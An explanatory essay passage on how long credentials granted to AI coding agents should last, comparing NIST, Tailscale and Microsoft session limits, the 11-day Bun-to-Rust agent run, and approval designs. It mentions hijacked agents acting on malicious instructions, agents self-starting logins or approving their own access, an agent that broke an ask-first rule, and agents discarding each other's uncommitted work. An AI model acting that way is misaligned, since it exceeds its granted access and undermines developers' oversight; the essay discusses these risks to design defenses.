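Security engineers have a related disagreement about how often people should have to log in again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favours firm limits. Its current rules are in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues), and its *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets different limits for three levels of login security.

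| Level | What the user needs to log in | Overall limit | Inactivity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One proof of identity is enough | 30 days, recommended | Optional |
| 2 | Two separate proofs | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended |
| 3 | A private key that nobody can export, plus a second proof | 12 hours, required | 15 minutes, recommended |

NIST's *Session Management* explains that repeated logins confirm that the person hasn't walked away without logging out. But it prefers sessions to constant requests for credentials, because those requests give people a reason to find workarounds. For example, nferch (2024), a 1Password user, worked in tmux, a program that divides a terminal into several panes, and had to approve each pane separately. In *CLI authorization expiry*, they asked whether 1Password's ten-minute idle limit could be changed, and an employee replied that it couldn't.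 The user had already thought of a way to make all the panes look like one terminal, which would have removed the separation between them.

Pennarun (2025), in *Frequent reauth doesn't make you more secure*, argues that frequent logins mostly address the wrong threat. Most attackers are remote, he says, and each extra login gives them another chance to trick the user into revealing a password. A locked screen already stops somebody who walks up to an unattended laptop. He accepts a 15-minute session for a bank, but says that limits of seven or 30 days are too long to stop a hijacked session and short enough to be annoying. He would rather check that the user is present just before a sensitive action, and cancel access quickly when something changes. His employer, Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, sells products that do both.

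Microsoft takes a similar view in its guidance for Entra ID, its login service for organisations. By default, sessions last for a rolling period of 90 days, because people who get used to typing their passwords without thinking may type them into a malicious prompt. A password change or a disabled account ends the session sooner. Microsoft suggests tighter limits in some cases, such as shared devices and critical business applications.

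The two sides agree that a valuable target justifies a shorter session, though 90 days is still far longer than NIST's 24 hours. Both are discussing people at a keyboard. A locked screen stops a passer-by but not an agent that is already running. NIST defines inactivity by what the user does, so an agent's commands arguably shouldn't reset the inactivity timer. It also forbids services to treat an access token alone as evidence that the user is present, since the token may remain valid long after they leave.

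According to Tailscale's *Key expiry*, an administrator can make devices log in again after one to 180 days, but expiry is off by default for devices with a tag, a label that administrators typically put on servers. This default avoids an outage when nobody is there to log in, but it also leaves those machines with keys that don't expire.

Pennarun's argument is a good reason to ask people less often, but not to give an agent a long-lived credential. A tool can replace a credential every 15 minutes without showing a prompt. It needs to interrupt the developer only for decisions, such as whether to begin the migration.

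### A task that takes 11 days

Some agents work for much longer than all but the longest of these session limits. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript, into Rust from an original of more than 535,000 lines of code. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows continuously over 11 days in May, with as many as 64 copies of Claude working at once. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release model.

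If the agents had needed access throughout the 11 days, a 12-hour limit would have required Sumner to log in 22 times. Logging in twice a day is tolerable if the times are 09:00 and 21:00. If he had logged in only at 09:00, the agents would have lost access every night and the job would have taken about twice as long. The agents made 798 commits (saved sets of changes) between 01:00 and 04:00 on 6 May alone.

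The table compares four ways of providing access, assuming that each credential expires no later than its window. The example is a hypothetical daily step that needs ten minutes of privileged access, such as publishing a test version.

| Arrangement | Approvals by a person | Total time access is open | Longest use of one copied credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 11-day window | 1 | 264 hours | 264 hours |
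| 12-hour windows | 22 | 264 hours | 12 hours |
| Automatic renewal every 15 minutes | 1 | 264 hours | 15 minutes, unless the thief can also renew it |
| A ten-minute window each day | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 10 minutes |

Automatic renewal is the best of the first three against theft, but it doesn't restrict the agents. If one of them reads a malicious instruction on the third day, it still has valid access for the remaining eight days. Something also has to keep renewing the credentials for 11 days, which `aws login` can't do because its sessions end after 12 hours.

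Separate windows reduce the time available for both theft and misuse by more than 99%, but they suit only steps that are rare and easy to identify. Sumner's agents committed and pushed code constantly, and later relied on automated test results to decide what to fix. Asking him to approve each of the 6,502 commits would have been impractical. A sensible compromise for such a job would be to automatically renew access to one branch (a separate line of changes) of one repository, and to open a new window whenever an agent needs to merge or publish the work. The agents also need uninterrupted access to the language model, for which a spending cap is more useful than a deadline.

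A person watching the work may prevent more harm than any of these limits. About two minutes after Sumner started the agents on all 1,448 files, they began to interfere with one another. One set aside uncommitted changes, another restored them, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid such commands. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and checked their output for problems.

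If nobody is watching, the developer has to decide in advance what the agent does when its access ends. The agent could save its work and wait, or continue with tasks that don't need the access. A similar problem arises in Claude Code's auto mode when the classifier keeps blocking an agent. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, auto mode normally asks the user, but in an unattended run it ends the process because there is nobody to ask.

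### Who opens the window

An agent can also start the login itself. AWS publishes instructions for agents on obtaining credentials for a developer. The agent must ask a question such as "Shall I proceed with aws login?" and wait for the answer. It must then run the command itself and must not tell the developer to run it.

This is convenient, and the developer still has to sign in or choose an active session in the browser. But only an instruction makes the agent ask in the terminal first, and PocketOS's agent broke a similar rule. A hijacked agent could run `aws login` without asking, and a busy developer might click through the page that appears. An agent that can control the browser could presumably choose the active session itself. The suggested question also omits what the access is for and how long it will last, which could be up to 12 hours.

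Approval on a separate device, such as a phone, is harder for the agent to fake. The request should name the database, the task and the end time, and the approval service should take those details from the grant, not from the agent's description. But the person can still approve the request without reading it. Attackers exploit this by sending login requests to someone's phone until that person accepts one, and Pennarun says the problem gets worse as people receive more genuine requests.

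Alternatively, a second person can open the window, as in hoop.dev's reviews. This prevents an agent running under an ordinary login, or a hurried developer, from approving its own request. But the reviewer may know less about the task than the developer, and can also suffer from approval fatigue. A request at 02:00 will also either wake a reviewer or wait until morning.

The developer's approval is therefore enough for work that is easy to undo, as long as the agent can't give that approval itself. A second person's approval is worth the delay when a mistake could destroy live data. Half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already require additional human review for high-risk changes. The reviewer should see the migration script as well as the requested duration, because a half-hour window is reasonable only if the script is good.

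### A method for choosing the length

A developer can choose a length by estimating four quantities:

1. **How long does the privileged step take?** This is the minimum, and it excludes the time the agent spends writing and testing the script beforehand. The developer should open the window when the script is ready to run.
2. **How fast could serious harm occur?** If harm takes longer than the step, a window between the two can prevent it. If harm is faster, no usable window will, and the developer needs other limits.
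3. **How soon would somebody notice misuse and stop it?** The longer that would take, the more a short window helps against theft.
4. **What does an interruption cost?** The cost may be a few seconds for a fingerprint or several hours to repair a half-finished job. The higher it is, the more spare time the window should include.

The migration takes about 20 minutes. A 20-minute window can't prevent a deletion, but any window shorter than 50 minutes would keep a hijacked agent from copying the whole table at 1,000 rows a second. If nobody would notice a stolen password until 09:00 the next day, the password should expire when the window closes.

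The remaining question is how much spare time to add. Suppose the script commits its changes in batches, and cutting it off would mean two hours of repairs. The overrun chances in this table are invented, but a developer could estimate real ones from test runs.

| Window | Chance that the migration is still running at the end | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50% | 60 minutes |
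| 25 minutes | 10% | 12 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1% | 1.2 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 0.5% | 0.6 minutes |

Increasing the window from 25 to 30 minutes saves almost 11 minutes of repairs on average, which seems worth five more minutes of access. Adding another ten minutes saves only 36 seconds. Half an hour is therefore a reasonable choice, and the tool should close the window early if the migration finishes at 14:20. If the migration ran as a single transaction, an interruption would require only another 20-minute run, which would add two minutes on average with a 25-minute window. The developer could then choose 25 minutes.

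For this migration, the developer should review the script, have a colleague approve it, and open the window at 14:00 from a device the agent can't control. The agent's account should be able to run only the approved script.

A six-hour migration wouldn't necessarily need a six-hour window. The agent could use a five-minute window to start the approved script as a job that the database runs under its own account. The job would continue after the window closed, but the agent would have no access to the customer table while it ran.
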